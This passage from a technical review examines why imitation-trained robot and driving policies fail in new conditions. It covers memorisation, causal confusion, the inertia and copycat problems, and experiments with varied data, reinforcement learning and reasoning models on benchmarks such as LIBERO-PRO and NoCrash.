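He and colleagues then built an explicit lookup table. A network turns the camera images into a short code, and the program finds the training image with the most similar code and replays the movements that followed it. In familiar conditions, the diffusion policy and the lookup table both completed the task every time. When the program compared raw pixels instead of codes, it completed the task 63 per cent of the time. The lookup table took about 0.009 seconds to choose a movement, against 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy, and needed less than a hundredth of the memory.

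The lookup table can also detect an unfamiliar scene, because it measures how similar the scene is to the nearest training image. The researchers used this to trigger a safe fallback, but the robot could ask for help instead. The diffusion policy responds to a picture of a cat with a normal grasping movement and gives no warning.

The warning threshold is difficult to choose. In seven scenes with distractions, the system at one setting raised a warning in two and found the correct movement in the other five. At a stricter setting, it raised a warning in all seven, even though the cup was in a familiar place each time. A robot that asked for help at every such warning would often ask unnecessarily.

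These results come from one task and a very small dataset. In a separate simulation, He and colleagues trained a network with about 9.5 million parameters to generate points on the outline of a star. The network reproduced only its training points when it had 20 of them, but learned the shape when it had 100,000. Since memorisation depended on the amount of data, the cup experiment does not show that diffusion policies trained on far more demonstrations are also lookup tables.

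### Memorisation or narrow data

A robot that fails after a perturbation may have memorised its training episodes, or its training data may not have covered the new situation. Researchers can often tell which from how the robot fails, but not from the failure rate alone. If it reaches for the spot where the bottle used to be while the bottle stands in plain view, a stored location is controlling the movement. The cup experiment gives more precise evidence, because the researchers compared the robot's movements with individual demonstrations.

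RageVLA was trained on narrow data but did not replay memorised episodes; the shuffled-position check showed that it followed the positions it received. It still succeeded in only 45 per cent of LIBERO-10 episodes when objects had a different appearance, while OpenVLA, which failed every position test, succeeded in 81 per cent. Singh and Kanjilal blame RageVLA's low score on its training data, in which they had rearranged the objects but never changed their colours or textures.

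LIBERO's training data make the distinction harder to draw. If the soup is in the same place in all 50 demonstrations, "reach for the soup" and "reach for this spot" fit them equally well. A robot that learns the spot has stored a detail that will not carry over, but the detail belongs to the task and not to any single demonstration. Learning the spot is therefore weaker support than the diffusion policy's copying of individual demonstrations for the 2018 explanation that the agent had memorised its training examples.

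The test with exchanged positions could measure how often stored locations cause failures. Suppose the soup and the tomato sauce have changed places. A robot that relies on the old location will pick up the tomato sauce, while one that sees the soup but reaches badly will miss near the soup. Researchers could count both kinds of failure from recordings of the tests, and repeat the count as the object moves further from its original position. For π0.5, which adjusted well at 7 cm and failed completely at 35 cm, this would show whether the arm returns to its old target or reaches for the new one and misses.

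## Driving policies that stay stopped

Some simulated cars trained by imitation stop at a red light and never move off again. Like a robot that is lost and does not ask for help, they do nothing when they should act. But researchers attribute the cars' failure to a different cause, which does not require memorisation.

### Cars that do not restart

Driving policies trained by imitation can stop and then fail to start again, which Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their policy receives a camera image, the car's speed and a direction such as "turn left". It imitates a program that has access to the position of every vehicle and pedestrian. When the program's car is stopped, it is nearly always still stopped a moment later, so the policy can learn to apply no throttle whenever its speed is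 zero.

Suppose the program waits ten seconds at a light and the recording has ten steps per second. The program stays still on 99 of the 100 steps and pulls away on one. Codevilla and colleagues trained their policy to minimise the absolute difference between its actions and the program's. If the policy predicts from speed alone, the median action minimises that loss, and the median here is no throttle. The policy then matches the program on 99 per cent of the steps, but a car it controlled would never leave the light.

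Tests on recorded data can easily miss a policy that stays stopped. In these tests, researchers compare the policy's action at each recorded step with the driver's, but the next image always shows the car where the driver took it. A policy that fails to restart therefore gets one step wrong and then receives images of the car moving again. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions move the car, so a mistake affects everything that follows. The two kinds of test can even rank policies in opposite orders. In *Lao Siji* (2026), longer imitation training on recordings gave the smallest error on recorded data among the variants compared, but the largest increase in at-fault failures in closed-loop driving.

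Codevilla and colleagues built a closed-loop benchmark called NoCrash in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained their policy in one town under four kinds of weather. The test adds a second town and two new kinds of weather, with 25 routes and three levels of traffic. An episode succeeds if the car reaches its destination in time without a collision. The table shows the percentage of episodes that succeeded on empty roads for policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving.

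| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, training weather | 97 | 96 | 1 | 2 |
| Training town, new weather | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| New town, training weather | 66 | 72 | 13 | 8 |
| New town, new weather | 91 | 55 | 4 | 42 |

When both the town and the weather were new, training on ten times as much data lowered the success rate by 35 percentage points. Collisions became rarer, so timeouts account for the whole drop. In regular traffic under the same conditions, timeouts rose from 6 to 28 per cent.

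A car can also run out of time by getting lost, so Codevilla and colleagues counted the episodes in which the car stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these episodes rose with the amount of training data.

They argue that longer recordings add a lot of ordinary driving but few new rare events. That may be right, but restarts should make up about the same proportion of 10 hours of driving as of 100, so the imbalance alone doesn't explain why more data made performance worse. More data also helped slightly in the new town under familiar weather. Chance in training matters too, since of two policies that differed only in their random seeds, one hit other vehicles more often and the other tended to stop even when there was no hazard.

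As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as choose an action. This encourages the network to find visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road. With 10 hours of training data, success on empty roads in the new town with new weather rose from 66 to 90 per cent, although some cars still got stuck.

### More information and worse driving

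The speed reading can do harm even though it is useful to a driver. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains the problem using two imaginary driving policies. Both see the road, but only one also sees the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes.

In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the first policy learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives, the light comes on only if it brakes, and it brakes only if the light is on, so it doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The second policy has no light to rely on, so it must learn to respond to the pedestrian.

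The extra input lowers the training error because it predicts the teacher's action. It predicts the action equally well in recordings held out from training, so checking the policy on those won't expose the problem. The input stops predicting what the teacher would do only when the policy takes control, because the policy's own actions then determine whether the light is on. This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the teacher's action but does not cause it.

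De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in MountainCar, Hopper and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the inputs. The policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. But those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never matched them.

*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Dequan Wang and colleagues, compares a driving policy that saw the car's past positions with one that did not. The policy that saw them predicted held-out driving better, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other.

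To find the right inputs, de Haan and colleagues test what happens when the policy cannot use some of them:

1. They train one network with a random selection of its inputs hidden each time, and tell it which ones are hidden. With n inputs, this gives 2ⁿ possible policies in a single network.
2. The network acts for an episode with one selection of inputs, and they record the total reward.
3. They fit a weight to each input, so that the sum of the weights of the visible inputs predicts the reward.
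4. They choose the next selection at random, favouring inputs with high weights, and repeat. At the end they keep the selection with the highest predicted reward.

In the braking example, episodes would go badly whenever the network could see the light, so the light would get a negative weight.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the correct inputs within tens of episodes. But it needs each input to stand for one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs mathematically, the average reward fell from −137 to −145. They also tested the method only on fairly simple tasks in which they had planted the misleading cue themselves. The second step would mean letting bad policies drive if it were done on a real road.

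### Copying the previous action

Removing the speedometer isn't enough if the policy sees several recent images, because it can work out from them how the car was moving. It can then simply repeat the previous action, which researchers call the copycat problem. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, treat inertia as a special case of it. They argue that training will favour copying when

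average error of a good driving policy > share of steps at which the teacher's action changes

Suppose a policy that copies the previous action has an error of 1 each time the teacher changes its action and no error elsewhere. If the teacher changes its action on 1 per cent of steps, the copying policy has an average squared error of 0.01. A policy that responds correctly to the road, but is off by 0.15 at every step, has an average squared error of 0.0225. Training therefore favours the copying policy, even though the other one drives better.

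The argument does not depend on memorisation. Wen and colleagues assume enough data to prevent overfitting, so the inequality also holds for new recordings. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) state that the copycat problem is not overfitting, because error is low on both training and held-out recordings.

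Their remedy divides the policy into two networks. The first takes the recent images as input and learns to predict how the teacher's action will differ from the previous one. Knowing the previous action helps little with this prediction, so training does little to make the network store it. The second network chooses the action, using the current image and the information the first network extracted from the recent images.

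In dense traffic on NoCrash, the remedy raised the number of successful episodes in the training town from 34 to 52 out of 100. DAgger reached 43 with 150,000 extra queries to the teacher. In the new town, the remedy raised the number from 15 to 26.

Chuang and colleagues also tested directly for copying. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, and replaced all the earlier images with copies of the current one. The road ahead was unchanged, but the car now appeared to be standing still. An ordinary policy switched to stopping in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for the policy with the remedy.

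### Do current policies still do it?

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight driving models on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. Two models from 2023, UniAD and VAD, stood still for 46 and 48 per cent of the time. A rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulation stood still for 20 per cent of the time and succeeded on 91 per cent of the routes, so some waiting is clearly right. TFv6, the most successful of the learned models, also stood still for 20 per cent of the time, and SparseDriveV2 for only 7 per cent.

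Excessive stopping is therefore not a general feature of current models. These figures also do not show that UniAD and VAD stopped because of inertia. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not test the cause, and they found that the benchmark gave both models route directions unlike those in their training data.

*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that information about the car's own motion can still mislead a policy. It compares planners trained with and without the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn. The figures are closed-loop scores out of 100 on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving logs.

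| Network | Training | Without the car's own motion | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Behaviour cloning | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| Transformer | Behaviour cloning | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| Simple | Practice in a simulator | 78.8 | 90.4 |

In the last row, the planner drove during training and earned rewards for staying close to the recorded driver. The same information that slightly harmed the simple network under behaviour cloning helped it greatly when its own actions affected what happened next in training. These scores combine safety, progress and comfort, so they don't show how often a car got stuck.

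A moving car can also fail to stop. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. In 24 simulated scenes, the model had to brake to avoid a car that stopped ahead. It slowed down a little but still hit the car in 13 of them. When the other car drove on, there were no collisions.

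In separate simulated scenes, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's visual features whether something was in the way, so the model had not simply failed to detect obstacles. But removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Cercola and colleagues eliminated all the collisions in the 24 scenes, without retraining the model, by supplying the obstacle's exact position and steering the planning process away from it.

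So the strongest recent evidence is for reliance on past motion, and much less for cars that refuse to restart.

### Telling the two causes apart

The stuck car and the silent navigator both learn from data in which inaction is usually correct, but their rarer examples come from different sources. The car's recordings contain a restart at nearly every red light, regardless of how well the policy drives. The navigator's "ask" labels come largely from its own mistakes and, according to the 2018 explanation, disappear as it memorises its training tasks.

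Letting the agent act during training should therefore help the driving policy more than the navigator. If the car sits at a green light, the teacher labels every step "go", so standing still no longer predicts staying still in the training data. The navigator would gain little from more practice in houses it has already mastered.

The two causes can also combine. A speed measurement means the same thing in every town, but a green light or a clear road may look different in a new one. A policy that had memorised how its training town looked might then rely on its speed instead, which would fit the jump in timeouts when both town and weather were new.

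The 2018 navigator could have had a copying problem of its own. If the teacher seldom asked during training, the untouched budget that the help-request policy saw would have predicted continued silence. At test, the policy's own silence would have kept the budget untouched. Nguyen and colleagues did not test for this, but several observations could separate the causes in an agent that does not ask:

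- **Its response to a changed history.** Researchers could alter only the inputs that reveal its recent silence, or make one request on its behalf. If it then starts asking in the same situations, it was copying itself.
- **Its behaviour earlier in training.** They could save copies of the help-request policy throughout training and give each one the same recorded situations in which the finished agent was lost. If a shortage of mistakes is the cause, copies from before the "ask" labels became rare should ask more often.
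- **Its errors when the teacher decides.** On new tasks with the teacher choosing when to ask, a copying policy should still agree with the teacher most of the time and go wrong mainly where the teacher's decision changes. A policy that has seen too few mistakes should miss requests throughout, including when the teacher asks several times in a row.

Giving the rare examples more weight would be a poor way to tell the two causes apart, because it could help with both. When Wen and colleagues gave more weight to the steps where the teacher's action changed, success in dense traffic rose from 33 to 43 per cent. Extra weight on "ask" labels might also make a navigator ask more often, whether it had stayed silent because it was repeating its previous action or because its training included too few of its own mistakes.

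## Experiments that change the training data or the training method

Researchers can narrow down why a robot fails in new places by training it in two ways that differ in one respect, then testing both versions in the same new conditions. Few experiments change only one thing, but several come close.

### More places or more demonstrations

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) used behaviour cloning to train a robot arm on two tasks: pouring from a bottle into a mug, and putting a computer mouse on its mat. People recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places with a hand-held gripper, using a different bottle or mouse in each place. The researchers trained 21 policies per task, varying the number of places and the share of the demonstrations used. They tested every policy in eight new places with new objects, and graded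 each attempt from 0 to 1 without knowing which policy was in control.

Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With eight places, going from about 225 demonstrations to about 900 changed the pouring score from 0.69 to 0.63 and the mouse score from 0.62 to 0.56. Spreading the same number of demonstrations over more places helped a great deal. These scores, calculated from the published results, are for policies trained on about 450 demonstrations in total:

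| Places | Demonstrations per place | Pouring | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Every policy in the table was trained on about the same number of episodes, so memorisation of individual episodes can't easily explain why the policies trained in four places did so much worse. Those policies could have relied on details of the four places, or of the four objects in them. They could also have had too few examples showing what varies between places and what doesn't.

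Both the place and the object changed in this experiment. In another, Lin and colleagues changed only the place. With about 450 demonstrations, going from 4 places to 32 raised the pouring score from 0.50 to 0.80 but the mouse score only from 0.60 to 0.65. For the mouse, then, much of the benefit in the table probably came from practice with different mice.

The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number N of places:

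1 − score ≈ b × N^(−c)

where b and c are positive constants fitted to each task. Extrapolating from this, the researchers estimate that the mouse task would need 1,191 places to reach 0.99. That is a long way beyond the 32 they tried, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Lin and colleagues trained policies for four tasks with about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places. In new places, the policies succeeded in 85 to 92.5 per cent of attempts. Lin and colleagues don't report success rates for the training places, but these can't exceed 100 per cent, so the generalisation gap was at most 15 percentage points on any task.

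This result depended on variety and also on the policies' image network, which had already been trained on a large collection of pictures. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch on the pouring demonstrations, the score in new places fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

### Homes the robot has not seen

π0.5, the VLA that failed most of the LIBERO tests with exchanged objects, does much better in unfamiliar homes. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained versions of it on recordings of mobile robots in 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version received the same number of distinct samples, so the comparison isolates the number of locations fairly well. The robots then had to put dishes in a sink, put items in a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed in mock homes that were not in the training data.

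Performance generally improved with the number of training locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control trained on data from the test homes themselves, so unfamiliarity with the homes evidently made little difference by that point. This is a better comparison than the usual one between seen and unseen houses, because both robots attempted the same tasks in the same rooms.

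However, π0.5 needed the rest of its training data, which included data from other kinds of robot. When Black and colleagues left out this broader first stage of training, the model performed much worse, even when it was trained on data from the test homes. A robot can therefore do badly in a home it was trained on simply because it hasn't learned enough about handling objects.

How can the same model cope with a new kitchen and fail when two objects on a table change places? The version tested on LIBERO had received further training on LIBERO's demonstrations, which hardly vary in layout. Broad early training apparently does not protect a model from narrow training later on. (Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, have since introduced a successor to π0.5.)

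In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020) trained agents, mainly by imitation, on about 549,000 episodes in which one person gave another an instruction or a question in a simulated playroom. The rooms, furniture and toys changed every time. To test whether an agent could combine a colour and an object that it had only met separately, the researchers removed every orange duck from the training data. They conclude that their agents' abilities extend beyond the literal experiences in the dataset. However, an orange duck is a fairly small change for an agent that knows both ducks and orange things, and memorising any one room would have been of little use because the rooms kept changing.

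### Demonstrations that require a different movement

More demonstrations of the usual kind do not fix π0.5's poor generalisation on LIBERO. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained the model on between 25 and 100 per cent of the original data. With every amount they tried, success fell by at least 34 percentage points when objects swapped places or the instruction named a new goal.

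Their explanation is that LIBERO's demonstrations are ambiguous, because a policy can fit them equally well by looking for the soup or by linking the instruction to a familiar movement. More examples of that movement do not remove the ambiguity.

To find out what the robot was doing when it failed, the researchers labelled 381 of its attempts in altered scenes. In 52 per cent it carried out the original task, and in another 15 per cent it carried out another task from its training. In only 4 per cent did it make no coherent movement.

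Chen and colleagues also tested whether the arm was replaying fixed movements. When they moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. In nine further trials, they swapped objects and also shifted them. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but reached for whichever object now stood in the target's old place. π0.5 was therefore choosing the wrong object and then reaching for it competently. This is good evidence that the robot had stored a link between an instruction and a place, though it still used its cameras to carry out the movement.

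To address this, the researchers added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement. They mirrored the training scenes and the arm's path, ran the new path in the simulator and kept the successful attempts. They also changed the training method so that each demonstration and its counterpart contributed to the same update. Average success with exchanged positions rose from 36 to 59 per cent. Most of the gain came from the new demonstrations, and the change of method added 2 to 5 points in three of the four suites.

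Not every kind of variety helped. In the Object suite, mirroring the scenes from front to back required a new movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. The robot was then trained on conflicting movements for scenes that looked much alike, and its success rate on the original tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent. The same problem arose earlier with teachers who know more than their students, because an imitator can't learn a distinction that it can't see.

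The researchers repeated the experiment on a real robot arm, with 400 demonstrations for each of the main models. Success with objects in unseen positions rose from 3 attempts in 40 to 35 in 40. The number of demonstrations was fixed, so it can't explain the improvement.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Another option is to let the agent practise and reward it for success. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared this with further imitation in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers, and RL is reinforcement learning.) They started with a vision-language model that already had some imitation training. They then trained one copy with more imitation and another with rewards, using the same amount of computing for each.

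In one of their tasks, the model follows written directions through city streets, recognising landmarks such as restaurants on the way. The researchers trained it on routes in New York and tested it in other cities. In a separate test, they changed the vocabulary for actions. The model had to answer with compass directions such as "north" during training, but its instructions at test told it to use relative directions such as "left".

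| Test | Before (%) | After more imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |
| New vocabulary, with images (steps correct) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New vocabulary, text only (steps correct) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

The results for new cities are the most relevant to a robot in an unfamiliar house. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 18 routes, of which the model completed 3 at the start, 2 after more imitation and 14 after reinforcement learning. Even with so few routes, the 12-route difference between the two methods is unlikely to be due to chance.

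The vocabulary results show a narrower failure to generalise. Imitation made the model very good at one form of answer and almost useless at another, but this is little evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar places. A model that keeps answering "north" when its instructions call for "left" may still be able to find the route.

We can't tell how much of reinforcement learning's advantage came from rewards and how much from practice and feedback, because Chu and colleagues did not compare it with DAgger. The model that learned from rewards also acted for itself in training, received feedback on its answers from a checking program, and could revise them. In a card game, the study's second task, reinforcement learning raised success under unfamiliar rules by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round.

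*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) instead explains RL's better generalisation in terms of the training data, and proposes filtering the examples used for imitation to narrow the gap. If this explanation is right, imitation learners should be able to gain much of RL's advantage by training on better-chosen examples.

Reinforcement learning also has limits as a remedy for memorisation. When Chu and colleagues applied it to a model that had already had too much imitation training, the model kept using the old rule, and its performance under the new rules could not be restored. Reinforcement learning may need to start before the imitation training has gone too far.

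Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, made a similar comparison with a simulated robot arm. They used OpenVLA, which had to pick up an object and place it in a container. Training included 16 tables, 16 objects and varied positions. At test, the researchers introduced three groups of changes:

- Execution: new positions for the object, container or arm, and objects that moved during the attempt.
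- Semantics: new objects, containers and wording.
- Vision: new tables, textures and image noise.

Reinforcement learning did much better than imitation on execution, moderately better on semantics and about the same on vision. This is roughly what we should expect if its main benefit is practice at recovering from mistakes, since a robot that often misses the object in training can learn what to do after a miss. If reinforcement learning reduced memorisation in general, it should also have helped with unfamiliar tables and textures, where memorised visual details are no use.

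Chen and colleagues found even less benefit on LIBERO, where reinforcement learning after imitation changed π0.5's success rate with exchanged positions and new tasks by at most 4 points. This may be because a robot that practises in the original scenes succeeds by going to the remembered place and gets the full reward for doing so, and rewards discourage a memorised movement only where it fails.

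### Learning to move before learning instructions

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, changed the order in which a VLA learns. A recorded episode contains hundreds of images and movements but usually only one instruction. The part of the network that produces movements starts from random values, and it can fit much of the data by responding to the images and ignoring the words. Xu and colleagues therefore train it first without any instructions, and add the instructions in a second stage. They base this on Bayes' rule:

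P(movement | image, instruction) ∝ P(movement | image) × P(instruction | image, movement)

The first factor describes which movements make sense in a scene, whatever the robot's instruction. If a mug and a bowl are on the table, reaching for either makes sense. The second factor favours the movement that fits the instruction. The model learns the first factor in the first stage of training. In the second stage, it learns the second factor implicitly while continuing to adjust the first.

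The best evidence comes from a simulated pick-and-place task, in which the researchers trained their own model with and without the first stage:

| Test | Without first stage (%) | With first stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 88 | 98 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 56 | 84 |
| Unfamiliar containers | 66 | 92 |
| Unfamiliar objects and surroundings | 34 | 58 |

The first stage helped more in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. The gap between the first and last rows fell from 54 to 40 points but is still large.

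The results on LIBERO-PRO are less convincing. Xu and colleagues' best model averaged 27 per cent with exchanged positions and 28 per cent with new tasks, against the 21 and 1 per cent they give for π0.5. But the π0.5 figures match those on the public leaderboard, where the test software may have given the model the wrong instruction. According to the forum post described earlier, π0.5 scored 26 per cent on new tasks with the right instruction. If that is correct, the new method's lead on new tasks falls from 27 points to about 2.

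The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 and their own model on 30 demonstrations of each task and tested them on a real robot arm. π0.5 succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts with familiar objects and 16 of 40 when the objects, containers and surroundings were all new. Their model succeeded in 29 of 30 and 28 of 40. The success rate therefore fell by about 50 percentage points for π0.5 and 27 for their model. The models differ in many ways besides the order of training, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the simulated one.

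### A model that reasons before each movement

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only reinforcement learning to train a general-purpose vision-language model with 27 billion parameters to control a robot. Because the model never imitated demonstrations, it can't have memorised any. Before every movement, it receives camera images, reasons in words and outputs the gripper's next position. Ordinary control software then moves the arm there.

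The model attempts each task eight times from the same starting state and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes the choices in each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

If two attempts succeed and six fail, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the program discards the group because there is nothing to compare.

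Training on LIBERO raised success from 1.6 to 74.4 per cent, well below the 96.9 per cent that π0.5 achieves after imitating demonstrations of every task. On LIBERO-PRO the order reversed:

| Test | π0.5 (%) | Reasoning model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| New wording | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| New appearance | 96.0 | 60.2 |
| Exchanged positions | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75 | 57.4 |

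π0.5 is better wherever the movement it learned still works, and the reasoning model is better wherever it doesn't. With exchanged positions, the reasoning model kept 77 per cent of its original success rate and π0.5 kept 21 per cent.

This comparison also exaggerates the difference. Tang and colleagues took π0.5's LIBERO-PRO scores from the first version of Zhou and colleagues' paper instead of testing the model themselves, so the doubt about the instructions applies here too. If π0.5's true score on new tasks were 26, the reasoning model would still lead by about 31 points. When positions were exchanged, the reasoning model did about as well as RageVLA, which was trained on rearranged scenes, and the π0.5 that Chen and colleagues trained on mirrored scenes. Imitation can evidently reach the same level on this test if the demonstrations vary in the right way.

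The study also does not show that reinforcement learning made the reasoning model robust, because the researchers did not train the same model by imitation. The reasoning model also does much more reasoning before each movement than π0.5, and its success on LIBERO fell from 74.4 to 21.9 per cent when they reduced that reasoning. Tang and colleagues suggest that the ability to interpret an instruction and a scene came from the original model, and that reinforcement learning trained it to act on that interpretation. This seems plausible, because GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.6 per cent of the original LIBERO tasks through the same interface at its highest reasoning setting.

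All this reasoning takes time. Even on very fast hardware, the model needs about 4.3 seconds to decide on each movement.

### Programs written for each task

In *ASPIRE* (2026), by Lu and colleagues, a language model writes a program for each task instead of controlling the arm directly. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts at new tasks in LIBERO-PRO's Object suite and 45 per cent in the Goal suite. The Goal results varied widely between tasks, and the robot put the bowl on the plate in 88 per cent of attempts but never put it on the stove.

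Writing programs is not enough to produce such scores. Without the components called "engine" and "evolution", the system averaged 17 and 5 per cent. Restoring only the engine raised the averages to 95 and 42 per cent. Xu and colleagues report that CaP-X, another program-writing system, scored 18 and 17 per cent on the same tests.

Ranking these systems against π0.5 would be misleading, because a program-writing system prepares its program after receiving the new task, while π0.5 has to act immediately on what it learned from demonstrations of other tasks. Still, the high score on the Object suite shows that the robot can do the altered tasks, so impossible scenes don't explain π0.5's failures there.

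Scores also differ between studies of the same model. π0.5's success rate with exchanged positions is 21 per cent on the leaderboard, 27 per cent in the forum post and 36 per cent in Chen and colleagues' baseline. A new method that beats a published figure by 10 points may therefore be ahead because of differences in training or testing. Comparisons within one study are much more reliable. Among those on LIBERO-PRO, the mirrored demonstrations gave the clearest gain, at 23 points.

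### Robots that could not ask

None of these studies reports how often a robot asked for help, so they test only part of the 2018 explanation. More varied training reduced failures in new conditions, often by a lot. A robot that fails less needs less help, but it might be no better at noticing the failures that remain.

Varied training could reduce mistakes during training too, if the robot becomes good enough to handle all the variety. A help-request policy that learned only from those mistakes would then have too few examples again, although the robot would also need help less often.

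Learning from rewards does not remove this difficulty. Tang and colleagues' program discards every group of eight attempts that all succeed, so the model learns nothing more from a task it has mastered. If the model could also ask for help at a small penalty, as in YRC-Bench, asking on a mastered task would only lower its score.

The reasoning model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that was not part of its training. In 6 of the 12 failures, it used all 25 of its permitted moves without finishing the task. Its only available actions were arm movements, so it had no way to stop and request help.
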